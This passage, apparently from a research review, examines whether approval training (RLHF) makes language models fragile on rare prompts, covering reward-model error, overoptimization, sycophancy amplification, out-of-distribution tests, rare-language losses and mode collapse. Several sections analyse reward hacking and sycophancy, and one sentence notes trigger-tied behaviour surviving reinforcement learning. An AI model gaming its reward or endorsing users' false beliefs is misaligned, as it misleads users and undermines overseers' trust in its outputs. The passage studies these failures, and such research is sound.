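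Suppose a developer collects 10,000 comparisons, 9,900 on common prompts and 100 on rare ones, and nothing learned from one group carries over to the other. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that fitting a reward model with a linear final layer amounts to logistic regression, so the usual formula for logistic regression gives the sampling error. If raters are evenly split between two types of reply, the standard error of the estimated score gap is 2/√n, where n is the number of comparisons in the group. That is about 0.02 for the common group and 0.2 for the rare one, which is about ten times larger because the rare group has 99 times less data.

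Optimization magnifies this difference. Suppose a model writes 16 equally good replies, and the errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed. The highest of the 16 errors averages about 1.8 standard deviations above zero, so choosing the highest-scoring reply picks one that the reward model overrates by about 0.035 on a common prompt and 0.35 on a rare one.

An overrated reply can be as good as the alternatives, and in this example all 16 replies are equally good. If their true quality also varies, with a standard deviation of 0.2, choosing the highest score improves quality by about 0.35 on common prompts and 0.25 on rare ones. In this example, then, scarce data makes replies to rare prompts improve less than replies to common ones. Replies to rare prompts would get worse only if the scoring errors favoured bad replies.

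This example also departs from HOT because the neglect comes from drawing prompts at random from ordinary use, not from optimization. If the loss is the squared error of the reward estimate, the PLR rule with b = 1 would assign the rare group about 913 comparisons instead of 100, reducing that group's squared error by 89% and the average squared error by 40%. A developer who optimized the data budget would therefore neglect rare prompts less than one who sampled at random.

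*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) focuses on what a scoring error does during a single training update. In the common type of training it studies, the model writes several replies to a prompt, and the update makes replies that score above the group's average more probable and the others less probable. An error matters most when it puts a reply on the wrong side of the average. In the example above, a reply that is truly 0.2 worse than average would almost never score above average on a common prompt, but would do so about 16% of the time on a rare one.

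Ono and colleagues estimate how much the reward model's final layer would have to change to reverse each update, and give less weight to the updates that are easiest to reverse. This reduced reward hacking on a summarization task and a general instruction-following task. Other researchers train several reward models and act cautiously where the models disagree, but Ono and colleagues note that this fails when all the models share the same error. Reward models trained on the same few rare comparisons may well share errors.

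### When further optimization lowers quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the best-known measurements of reward hacking in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using GPT-3 models. Because human labels are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, which they used to train and test smaller reward models. They then optimized language models against the smaller ones. At first, the scores from both the large and the smaller reward model rose. Later, the large model's scores fell while the smaller model's kept rising, which is called overoptimization.

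When optimization meant picking the best of n replies, the true gain closely followed d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had much the same effect as stopping earlier. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, so 100 comparisons on rare inputs would be nearly useless unless what the model learned from common inputs also applied to rare ones.

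Gao and colleagues also showed why random error alone couldn't explain the decline. If a score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, optimizing the score partly selects for noise, but true quality still rises with the score. They attributed the decline mainly to replies unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary replies that longer is better, and training then produces replies so long that extra length no longer improves them.

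If a reward model makes larger errors on unfamiliar replies, choosing replies by score can make them worse, even if those errors average zero. Suppose that eight of 16 replies are ordinary, with scoring errors of about 0.02. The other eight are strange, worse by 0.2, and have scoring errors of about 0.5. A strange reply gets the highest score about 95% of the time, so choosing by score gives worse results than choosing at random. Optimization could plausibly make replies worse in absolute terms this way, and this is more likely on rare prompts if more of the replies to them are unfamiliar to the reward model.

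*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also reports overoptimization in methods like DPO, which have no separate reward model, and finds that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fits there too. Aouad and colleagues repeated the basic experiment with newer models and up to 300,000 comparisons, and found that the highest achievable gain grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They also argue that the KL budget should grow with that logarithm, because exceeding this budget risks overoptimization.

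For 9,900 common and 100 rare comparisons, and ignoring constants, this law implies that the best achievable gain on rare prompts is about 71% of the gain on common ones, and that quality on rare prompts starts to decline at half the KL divergence. But developers usually set a single λ, or a single stopping point, for all prompts. If they choose it for the best average result, they in effect choose it for the common prompts and over-optimize on the rare ones. This effect of frequency, through a setting that all prompts share, may be the closest parallel to HOT in approval training.

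The damage would probably be modest. By Gao and colleagues' formula, going to twice the best KL divergence loses only about 17% of the peak gain. The divergence would have to reach four times the best value before replies to rare prompts were no better than before training. By Aouad and colleagues' rule, that corresponds to about 10 rare comparisons rather than 100. This rough calculation combines two formulas and applies them to much less data than either team studied, but it suggests that a shared λ causes relative neglect much more easily than absolute worsening.

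### Heavy-tailed reward errors

A KL penalty can fail in a different way if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied heavy-tailed reward errors, where the chance of an error above a given size falls more slowly than any exponential as that size increases. They proved that a model can then achieve an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence from the reference model, while its replies are on average no better than the reference model's.

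A model can raise its average score with little KL divergence by occasionally producing extremely overrated replies. Suppose that the chance of a score above t is t⁻³, so the reference model scores above 1,000 once in a billion replies. Raising that to once in a thousand adds at least 1 to the average score, at a KL divergence of only about 0.013. If scores instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the same gain would require a divergence of 0.5. In the heavy-tailed case, using a cutoff of a million instead of a thousand gives the same gain with a divergence hundreds of times smaller still.

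Such a model would behave normally almost all the time and rarely give an extreme reply. That resembles "fewer but more severe" failures, but the failures are rare outputs that could occur even on an ordinary prompt. The mechanism also differs from HOT. In the forest model, a thin-tailed distribution of sparks produced a heavy-tailed distribution of fire sizes, whereas here the reward errors are already heavy-tailed.

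Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in two public reward models. Both models' scores for replies written by a chat model were close to normally distributed, though one model's scores for random strings of tokens were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for strings that would earn extreme scores. Using the best one in 1% of replies would have added less than 0.03 to the average score, at a KL divergence of about 13. These results are good evidence against the extreme scenario for those two reward models. But the researchers didn't sample replies to rare prompts separately, and light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors without guaranteeing them.

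If errors are light-tailed and unrelated to quality, weakening the KL penalty keeps improving the average reply. The factor exp(r/λ) then splits into one factor for quality and one for error, so favouring high scores still favours quality. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this seems to contradict Gao and colleagues' experiments, in which quality eventually declined. They attribute the decline to real reward errors being related to quality, so that the most overrated replies tend to be bad ones.

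### Failures that raters reward

Such a relationship can arise because raters prefer the bad replies. Gao and colleagues exclude this possibility from their experiments by defining the large reward model's scores as correct. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyze this possibility for sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's beliefs even when they are wrong. They assume unlimited preference data and exact optimization, so neither scarce data nor limited training can cause the sycophancy in their analysis.

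Starting from the formula for π*, they show how training changes the rate of any behaviour on a given prompt:

change in rate = Cov(g, exp(r/λ)) / Z(x)

Here g is 1 if a reply shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, and the covariance is over the reference model's replies. Training therefore increases sycophancy on a prompt exactly when sycophantic replies have a higher average value of exp(r/λ) than replies that correct the user. When λ is large, this reduces to comparing their average scores. When λ is small, a few sycophantic replies with extremely high scores can be enough to increase sycophancy, even if most sycophantic replies score poorly.

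Suppose the reference model endorses a user's mistake 20% of the time, and endorsements score 0.5 higher than corrections. Training raises the rate to about 40% with λ = 0.5 and to about 65% with λ = 0.25. More comparisons from the same raters would only reinforce the reward model's error. If the reference model never endorsed the mistake, though, this idealized form of training couldn't introduce the behaviour.

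Shapira and colleagues trace the difference in scores to the raters. For each pair of an endorsing and a correcting reply, they take the log odds that raters prefer the endorsement, then average these over all pairs. If the average is positive, a reward model that can represent the raters' preferences will score endorsements higher on average. Near-unanimous rejection of a few terrible replies can outweigh a mild preference for endorsement in most pairs. For example, if 60% of raters prefer the endorsement in nine pairs out of ten, but 99% prefer the correction in the tenth, the average is slightly negative.

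To see how often the condition holds, the researchers added users' mistaken beliefs to factual questions. For each prompt, they had public reward models score 64 replies that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger sets increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others. This strongly supports the theory, because the same optimization moved behaviour in opposite directions, as expected from the average scores.

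This mechanism doesn't depend on how rare an input is, and factual questions that contain a false belief are not rare. Rater error would cause fragility to rare inputs in particular only if raters were wrong more often about those inputs. They may be, for instance where judging a reply takes expertise they lack, or where only a small minority of users reward harmful answers. But the fault would then be in the raters' judgments, not in the neglect of rare inputs during training. A developer who finds a weakness on rare prompts can distinguish the two causes by collecting more comparisons on those prompts, which should improve the replies if the cause is neglect but won't if raters reward the failure.

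### Whether anything is conserved

Bode's integral makes a trade-off unavoidable for feedback controllers. None of the results above is a similar law for language models. The closest is that the probabilities of all the replies to a prompt must add up to 1, so making one reply more likely makes others less likely. But this constraint applies to each prompt separately, and developers want bad replies to become less likely. Aouad and colleagues' law limits how much can be gained from a given amount of data, but it doesn't require a gain on one kind of prompt to cause a loss on another.

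The exact optimum rules out a general law of this kind, because a model that can represent any set of probabilities can reach the best result on every prompt at once if the scores are accurate. A weaker law might hold for models of a fixed size, but developers could relax it by building larger ones. The case for HOT in language models therefore has to be empirical.

### Observations for and against a HOT account

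The features that Carlson and Doyle expect of a HOT system lead to different predictions about approval training than the other explanations do.

| Test | Result in favour of HOT | Result against it |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the same model with the common and rare kinds of prompt swapped | The weakness moves to whichever kind is now rare | The same kind stays weak, so it is probably harder, or raters misjudge it |
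| Follow failures on rare prompts from the SFT model onwards | They rise while failures on common prompts fall | Both fall, even if rare prompts improve less |
| Train a larger model on the same data | The damage to rare prompts shrinks, because there is less competition for capacity | The damage stays the same or grows |
| Move part of a fixed labelling budget to rare prompts | Rare prompts improve and common ones get slightly worse | Rare prompts don't improve, or both kinds do |
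| Replace human approval with a program that checks answers | The same weakness appears, since HOT doesn't depend on who sets the goal | The weakness disappears, so errors in approval were the cause |
| Make small random changes to the parameters | The approval-trained model degrades more than the SFT model | Both degrade equally |

The swap is the most informative of these tests because it changes only the frequencies, and HOT is a theory about the effect of frequency. Tracking failures from the SFT model onwards is much easier, but a rise in failures on rare prompts could also come from overoptimization or raters' mistakes. A power law in the severity of failures would be even weaker evidence, since heavy-tailed reward errors could also produce one.

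## Tests on unfamiliar inputs and after small changes to the model

Swapping the common and rare kinds of prompt would mean training the same model twice on specially built data. Most researchers instead train a model on one kind of input and test it on another, which takes less work. The test inputs are called out-of-distribution (OOD) because they come from a different source or kind of data than the training inputs. OOD inputs are an imperfect substitute for rare ones. A news article is OOD for a model that learned to summarize Reddit posts, but people often ask assistants to summarize the news. Still, if approval training makes models fragile to inputs their developers didn't plan for, some of that fragility should appear in these tests.

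### RLHF and imitation on shifted inputs

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) compared SFT and RLHF versions of LLaMA 7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter base model. For summarization, they trained an SFT model on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries and a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons. They then optimized the SFT model against the reward model with λ = 0.05. They tested the models on other Reddit posts and on news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*.

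The instruction-following tests used models that the AlpacaFarm project had already trained from LLaMA 7B. One test set contained new instructions generated in the same way as the training instructions. AlpacaEval, which collects prompts from several other public datasets, differed somewhat from the training data. The hardest set, Sequential Instructions, contained requests with several steps, such as summarizing the history of the Cold War, explaining its outcome and discussing its significance today.

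GPT-4 compared each output with a reference answer, and the win rate is the percentage of outputs it rated better than the reference. The generalization gap is the win rate on familiar inputs minus the win rate on OOD ones. Kirk and colleagues also tested best-of-16, in which the SFT model generates 16 outputs and the reward model picks one. This helps separate the effect of the reward model from that of reinforcement learning.

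RLHF had a higher win rate than SFT on every test set, familiar or not. All the models did worse on news articles than on Reddit posts, by similar amounts. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs was also similar across models on AlpacaEval, though when GPT-4 compared RLHF and SFT outputs directly, RLHF's win rate was about 3.5 points higher on AlpacaEval than on familiar instructions. RLHF's gap was much smaller than SFT's only on Sequential Instructions. Kirk and colleagues therefore call the results mixed once they allow for performance on familiar inputs, because RLHF generalized better under the largest shift and about as well or slightly worse under the others.

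These results count against the simple form of the hypothesis, which predicts that RLHF's lead over SFT will shrink as inputs become less familiar. In instruction following, the lead grew. RLHF also outperformed SFT on every test set.

A second set of experiments supports the same conclusion. Kirk and colleagues trained OPT models, an older family from Meta, with between 125 million and 6.7 billion parameters, on parts of the Reddit data. They split the data in three ways. In the first, models learned from posts shorter than 245 words and summarized longer ones. In the second, they learned only from a forum about relationships and summarized posts from all the others. The third split was based on how positive the text was. At the largest size, RLHF beat SFT on the unfamiliar part of all three splits, and its generalization gap shrank as the models grew.

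The choice of judge matters, though. GPT-4's choices matched existing human preferences about as often as people agreed with one another, roughly 70% of the time for Reddit posts and 66% for news. But Kirk and colleagues also had two people label outputs for 25 inputs from each summarization test set. On news articles, GPT-4 chose the RLHF summary over the reference 24% of the time and the SFT summary over the reference 8% of the time, while the human labelers chose each 30% of the time. On Reddit posts, the labelers chose the RLHF summary 48% of the time and the SFT summary 40%. By the human labels, RLHF's lead on Reddit posts disappeared on news articles. Twenty-five inputs per test set are far too few to establish this, but the human labels don't confirm that RLHF is better on news.

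The shifts are also moderate. A base model trained on a large part of the web has plenty of news in its training data, and requests with three steps are ordinary. All the scores are averages. If RLHF turned five passable answers out of 500 into dangerous ones, the win rate would fall by at most one percentage point. Distributionally robust versions of RLHF optimize for unfavourable mixes of prompts because an average can hide such cases. For both reasons, the experiments can't test concentration. Because they compare RLHF with SFT, they also don't show whether imitation and RLHF together made the model worse than LLaMA 7B at anything.

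### Less variety for the same input

Kirk and colleagues also sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 inputs and measured how much they varied. They counted distinct sequences of words, compared meanings, and checked whether summaries contradicted one another. On the first two measures, the RLHF summaries of a given post varied much less than the SFT ones. The third showed no meaningful difference.

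When the researchers instead took one summary from each of many inputs, the difference in variety between RLHF and SFT was much smaller. For the largest OPT model, summaries of the same post scored 0.06 for variety in meaning with RLHF and 0.45 with SFT, while summaries of different posts scored 0.73 with both. The RLHF version's summaries of any one post were therefore nearly the same in meaning, but they still differed from post to post. For instruction following, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful differences, perhaps because their measures suit short outputs.

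A larger λ reduced both variety and performance, although they had expected it to preserve more of the SFT model's variety. They suspect that generalization and variety conflict to some extent, but that current methods lose more variety than necessary. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) supports the second point with a version of RLHF that produced more varied outputs and scored higher on an OOD test.

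Low variety makes a failure harder to fix by trying again, though it isn't evidence for any of the three claims. If a model's 16 answers to a prompt are nearly identical and one is bad, the others probably are too. With the SFT model, by contrast, a user who tries again might get a better answer.

### How much depends on the examples

SFT's weakness on unfamiliar inputs may come more from its training data than from imitation itself. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) traces much of the weakness to training sets that repeat the same prompt wording. On decision-making tasks, SFT with varied prompts and worked reasoning matched or exceeded reinforcement learning, including when the instructions changed. These tasks differ from summarization and chat, but the result suggests that RLHF's lead in Kirk and colleagues' experiments was partly due to a weak SFT baseline.

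*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) gives a theoretical reason. In its simplified setting, SFT and reinforcement learning both become accurate on familiar problems. SFT is also guaranteed to solve unfamiliar ones, but only if each solution method they need makes up more than a threshold share of the training examples. Reinforcement learning does better on unfamiliar problems because it explores and ends up with a balanced mix of answers.

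This seems to conflict with the loss of variety that Kirk and colleagues measured. The difference probably comes from the reward. Several methods can reach a correct answer and earn the same score, but a reward model almost always scores one summary above another, which pushes the model toward the higher-scoring one. If that is right, exploration is a benefit of reinforcement learning in general, and optimizing for approval may lose part of that benefit.

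### Reward models away from their training data

RLHF can only be as good as the scores it optimizes, so fragility might begin in the reward model. But Kirk and colleagues' reward model predicted human preferences only slightly less accurately on summaries of news articles (71.6%) than on summaries of Reddit posts (75.8%). People also agree with one another less about news summaries, so the reward model may not have become worse at all.

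Reward models may be less reliable on unfamiliar replies. Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate halves of their data and found that the two diverged at high scores. Larger reward models held up better, but one of the team's reward models still failed badly on a question about how American presidential elections work. It strongly preferred a fluent answer with false details to an honest admission of ignorance. People had written both answers, but all the replies compared in training came from language models, so this kind of text was probably new to it.

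*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested this more systematically. It started from RewardBench, a standard test in which a reward model has to score the better of two replies higher, and altered the items in 28 ways that shouldn't change which reply is better. Some changes were ordinary, such as paraphrases and typing errors. Others were odd, such as putting ten quotation marks around every text. Among ten of the highest-ranked reward models, all types and sizes lost accuracy, in some cases falling below chance. Seven of the ten output a score, and the best of these was no longer the most accurate of them under 18 of the 28 changes.

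The clearest example comes from the math problems in RewardBench, where the correct solution always puts its final answer in a box and the wrong one always puts it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one reward model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%, apparently because it had partly learned to favor boxed answers.

To reduce the problem, they trained a reward model to give similar scores to a reply and its paraphrase. The table compares its accuracy with that of a reward model trained the standard way.

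| Kind of item | Standard, original items | Standard, altered items | Paraphrase-trained, original items | Paraphrase-trained, altered items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

Except on safety items, the paraphrase-trained reward model was somewhat less accurate than the other model on the original items and somewhat more accurate on the altered ones. Newman and colleagues' cautious forest planter made a similar trade-off. It was worthwhile here, because when Wu and colleagues used the two reward models to choose or train replies, another language model preferred the results from the paraphrase-trained one in up to 59% of cases. The training data contained no items specifically about safety, and the paraphrase-trained model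 was less accurate on both the original and altered versions of those items.

None of this measures an assistant's behaviour, so it doesn't test any of the three claims. But the account in which scarce data leads to neglect depends on reward error growing on unfamiliar inputs, and this evidence supports that. The form of a reply seems to matter more than its topic, which suggests looking for fragility in unusual formats as well as unusual subjects.

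### Rare languages before and after post-training

Languages are a convenient way to test the effect of rarity, because researchers can estimate how common each one is. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) compares base and post-trained versions of models from six families in 101 languages. Each of its 121,305 test items is a pair of sentences that differ in one inflection, such as "many details remain" and "many details remains". A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

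They grouped the languages by how much text each has in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web. The accuracies below are averages for the largest model in each family. The last two columns are calculated from them.

| Text in Common Crawl | Languages | Base accuracy | Post-trained accuracy | Rise in error rate | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100 billion tokens | 7 | 97.9% | 94.5% | 155% | 7% |
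| 1–100 billion | 38 | 93.9% | 89.9% | 64% | 9% |
| 10 million–1 billion | 20 | 83.2% | 79.0% | 25% | 13% |
| Under 10 million | 36 | 65.3% | 62.5% | 8% | 18% |

Accuracy fell in every group of languages, common and rare. Whether it fell more for rare languages depends on the measure. They lost the fewest percentage points, and their error rate rose by the smallest proportion. But a model that is close to guessing has little accuracy left to lose, so Chen and Jumelet prefer to measure the loss as a share of above-chance accuracy. By that measure, the rarest languages lost more than twice as much as the most common ones.

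Results on individual items support their view. Of the items that the base version of Google's Gemma 4 got right, the post-trained version lost 8.0% in the most common languages and 25.4% in the rarest. Many of the items lost in the rarest languages were probably lucky guesses that any change could reverse, so Chen and Jumelet compared items on which the base models had favoured the right sentence by the same margin. The odds of losing an item were still 2.3 to 4.3 times higher in the rarest languages, in every model family. Losses were also greater for rare grammatical forms. Gemma 4 lost 37.4% of items that depend on the dual, a form some languages use for exactly two things, but 11.7% of those in the third person.

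In the earlier Gemma 3 family, larger models lost less accuracy. The share of above-chance accuracy lost fell from 23.4% in the smallest model to 7.1% in the largest for the most common languages, and from 35.9% to 20.6% for the rarest. These smaller losses fit HOT's prediction, but the relative gap between common and rare languages widened. The rarest languages lost about 1.5 times as much as the most common ones in the smallest model, and about 2.9 times as much in the largest.

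It is much less clear that approval training caused any of this. The loss of above-chance accuracy ranged from 1.4% in one model family to 30.9% in another, and the companies don't disclose their post-training methods. Format may explain part of the loss, because Chen and Jumelet gave the base models plain sentences but wrapped the same sentences in a chat format for the post-trained ones. When they instead asked the models which sentence was grammatical, average accuracy fell only from 70.1% before post-training to 69.6% after. That test is closer to how people use assistants, since users are more likely to ask questions than to inspect probabilities.

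Post-training can make a model considerably more useful even in a less common language. *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* (2025) compared versions of a model adapted to Basque. The instruction-tuned version had an average quality score of 4.57, against 3.99 for the base model with worked examples in its prompt and 2.98 without them. This is strong evidence that post-training does not make models worse at answering requests in absolute terms, at least where developers have adapted a model to the language. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), which also studied Basque, reports that post-training has widened the gap between languages. Both findings can be true, because a language can gain from post-training and still be relatively neglected if it gains less than English does.

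### Topics outside the target

For rare subjects, the case rests more on argument than on experiments. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that RLHF suppresses rare details because reward models learn from small datasets dominated by common cases, and training then favours generic answers. This is plausible and resembles the effect of scarce reward data on rare prompts, but it can't replace testing the same rare facts before and after RLHF.

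In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) tested the same models at each stage of training, though on broad topics. They trained four base models with up to 7 billion parameters on Anthropic's public data about helpful and harmless replies. The share of immoral acts that the models failed to recognize fell from 56.8% to about 40%. But accuracy on a test of common misconceptions fell by a quarter on average, and the share of stereotypical statements the models agreed with rose from under 40% to over 80%.

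Performance got worse in absolute terms on topics that the preference data didn't target. However, stereotypes and misconceptions aren't rare. Most of each decline happened during SFT, before any reward was optimized, so a comparison between SFT and RLHF, like Kirk and colleagues', would miss most of the damage. Training for human approval could still be partly responsible, because the SFT examples were the replies that people had preferred.

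### Good behaviour that depends on the training conditions

A model can also do well in training because it has learned to behave well specifically under the training conditions. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built such a model in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They put either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of easy multiple-choice science questions and used SFT to teach a small model two policies. One policy answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and the other does the reverse. The model then followed each policy about half the time.

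Next, they trained the model with reinforcement learning only on questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63%, close to the 65% the model had scored before the researchers altered it. Accuracy on B fell from 40% to zero, although the questions were the same. Training on B instead had the opposite effect.

The mathematics is short. Suppose that the model follows policy i with probability wᵢ, and that this policy earns an average reward rᵢ. The average reward is r̄ = Σ wᵢrᵢ. If each wᵢ is proportional to exp(ηᵢ), and training adjusts the numbers ηᵢ in the direction that raises r̄ fastest, then

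dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

A policy becomes more probable if its reward is above average and less probable otherwise. The formula doesn't include the policy's behavior on inputs outside training.

A small extension shows what can happen to prompts that are rare in training but not absent. Suppose that 99% of the prompts are labelled A and 1% B, and that the model starts with three equally likely policies: one answers only A, one answers only B, and one answers both. Success is then 67% on each label. The policy that answers only B gets almost no reward and soon becomes unlikely. The other two get average rewards of 0.99 and 1, so training barely favours one over the other. By the time success on A reaches 95%, success on B has fallen to about 55%. Longer training would reverse this fall, because the policy that answers both gets slightly more reward, but stopping early leaves the model worse on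 the rare prompts than it was at the start.

Barzdukas and colleagues repeated their experiment with more policies. After SFT on twenty policies that each answered questions with three of six labels, reinforcement learning on three labels raised accuracy on those labels to about 60% and cut it to zero on the other three. In another version, the labels were years, and the policies stopped answering after 2024, 2025 or 2026. Training on 2025 fixed that year, and further training on 2026 fixed that one, but accuracy on 2027 stayed at zero throughout. This suggests that developers who retrain on recent failures may not prevent later ones, but the result is partly built into the experiment, since none of the original policies answered questions from 2027.

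These experiments show that training can make a model worse in absolute terms outside the training conditions, even reducing its accuracy there to zero, but they don't show how often this happens. The researchers put the split behaviour into the model themselves and rewarded correctness rather than human approval. A shortage of capacity doesn't seem to be the cause, because accuracy on the untrained label also fell to zero in a model with 27 billion parameters. It is still unknown whether ordinary pretraining leaves models with similar split behaviours that approval training could select between.

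People can also search for prompts that make an approval-trained model misbehave. But they select those prompts for failure, so the results don't show how the model behaves on rare inputs that arise by accident.

### Small changes to the model

HOT also predicts fragility to design flaws, such as a misplaced tree in a firebreak. The equivalent in a language model is a small change to the parameters while the prompts stay the same. Measuring the effect of such a change tests HOT's account of how optimized systems fail, but it doesn't test any of the three claims about rare inputs.

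Adding random noise to a model's parameters can weaken the safe behaviour it learned in safety training, and so can quantization, which stores the parameters less precisely to save memory. But this supports HOT only if the same changes damage the SFT model less.

Later fine-tuning is harder to interpret than noise. Each step moves the parameters in the direction that most improves performance on the new data, so even a robust behaviour may disappear if the new data reward its opposite. Cases where the new data are unrelated to the behaviour that changes are more revealing. Barzdukas and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on a narrow task had much broader effects. In their own experiments, fine-tuning on 480 questions with one label was enough to remove every correct answer to questions with the other label, although nothing in the new data rewarded a refusal.

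Other behaviours survive later training well. In the Basque work, adapting an instruction-tuned English model gave better results than starting from a base model and teaching it to follow instructions, so this ability carried over into Basque. Unwanted behaviour can persist too. Barzdukas and colleagues note that behaviour tied to a particular trigger phrase has survived reinforcement learning when the phrase didn't occur in the new training prompts. Fine-tuning affects some behaviours more than others, depending on what the new data reward and which behaviours the model has learned to produce together.

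## Loss of variety in outputs

When Kirk and colleagues gave their RLHF models the same Reddit post 16 times, the models wrote nearly the same summary each time. Researchers call the extreme form of this mode collapse, where a model puts almost all its probability on one reply (the mode), even when many others would be just as good. This could make a model more fragile, because if its usual answer is wrong, nearly everyone who asks gets the wrong answer. It could also make it safer, because the replies that disappear may be the bad ones.

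### Measuring variety

Researchers usually measure variety by sampling several replies to one prompt and comparing them. The simplest measures count distinct sequences of words. Others use a second model to turn each reply into a list of numbers, so that replies with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then average the distances between the lists. The Vendi score converts such distances into an effective number of different replies. For 16 replies, it ranges from 1 if they all mean the same thing to 16 if they have nothing in common.

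For problems with checkable answers, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k. Measuring pass@k at a large k shows whether the model can still produce rare correct answers after training. If p falls from 1% to 0.1%, someone who tries once will hardly notice, but pass@256 falls from 92% to 23%.

These measures can disagree. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared stories by a base model and a post-trained version of it. The post-trained model's stories varied more in wording than the base model's (0.80 against 0.23) but less in meaning (0.20 against 0.54).

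### Why maximizing a reward narrows the output

With a KL penalty, the optimal probability of a reply is its probability under the reference model times a factor that grows exponentially with its score. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this to compare any two replies to the same prompt:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / λ)

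Suppose the reference model gives two replies equal probability, and one scores 0.1 higher. If λ is 0.001, a common setting according to GX-Chen and colleagues, the higher-scoring reply becomes about 10^43 times as probable as the other. Perfect optimization and unlimited data wouldn't prevent this, because the model that maximizes the objective has almost no variety.

In this way, approval training can turn a slight preference among raters into nearly uniform outputs. Suppose 55% of raters prefer reply A to reply B, and the reference model is equally likely to give either. A reward model that fits these raters scores A about 0.2 higher. With λ = 1, the trained model gives A 55% of the time, matching the share of raters who prefer it. With λ = 0.1, it gives A 88% of the time, and with λ = 0.05, 98%.

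If two replies earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of λ. For example, a correct solution that was 15 times less probable than another correct one remains so. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this case by rewarding a small model for producing either a 1 or a 2. In all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty, the model ended up producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the base model already favoured.

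The formula doesn't fully explain that result, since the optimum would have kept the base model's ratio. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop that could account for the rest. When the model happens to produce one correct answer more often than others, that answer is rewarded more often and becomes even more likely. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the pressure toward less variety to the goal of maximizing average reward, and the KL penalty only counteracts that pressure.

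*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. But it proves only that every reply possible under the reference model remains possible, and a reply with a probability of 10^−43 will never appear in practice.

### Where in post-training the variety goes

Karouzos and colleagues studied Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. They sampled 16 replies per prompt on 15 tasks from the 7-billion-parameter versions. SFT trained the Think version on reasoning written by two other models. The Instruct version started from Think's SFT model and trained on a broader mix of examples. Both then went through DPO and reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. The RL-Zero versions went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

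The table shows how much variety of meaning each stage added or removed, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss of variety came during SFT, before the models learned from any preferences. How much variety DPO removed depended on how much remained after SFT. The RL-Zero versions kept nearly all their variety but were much less reliable, solving 50–61% of a set of school mathematics problems at the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

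Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer without reasoning first. Accuracy fell, by as much as 32% on the hardest tasks, but variety didn't recover, so the loss of variety seems to come from the models' parameters rather than the answer format. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* also finds that SFT often reduces variety of meaning, and that the effect is worse in larger models.

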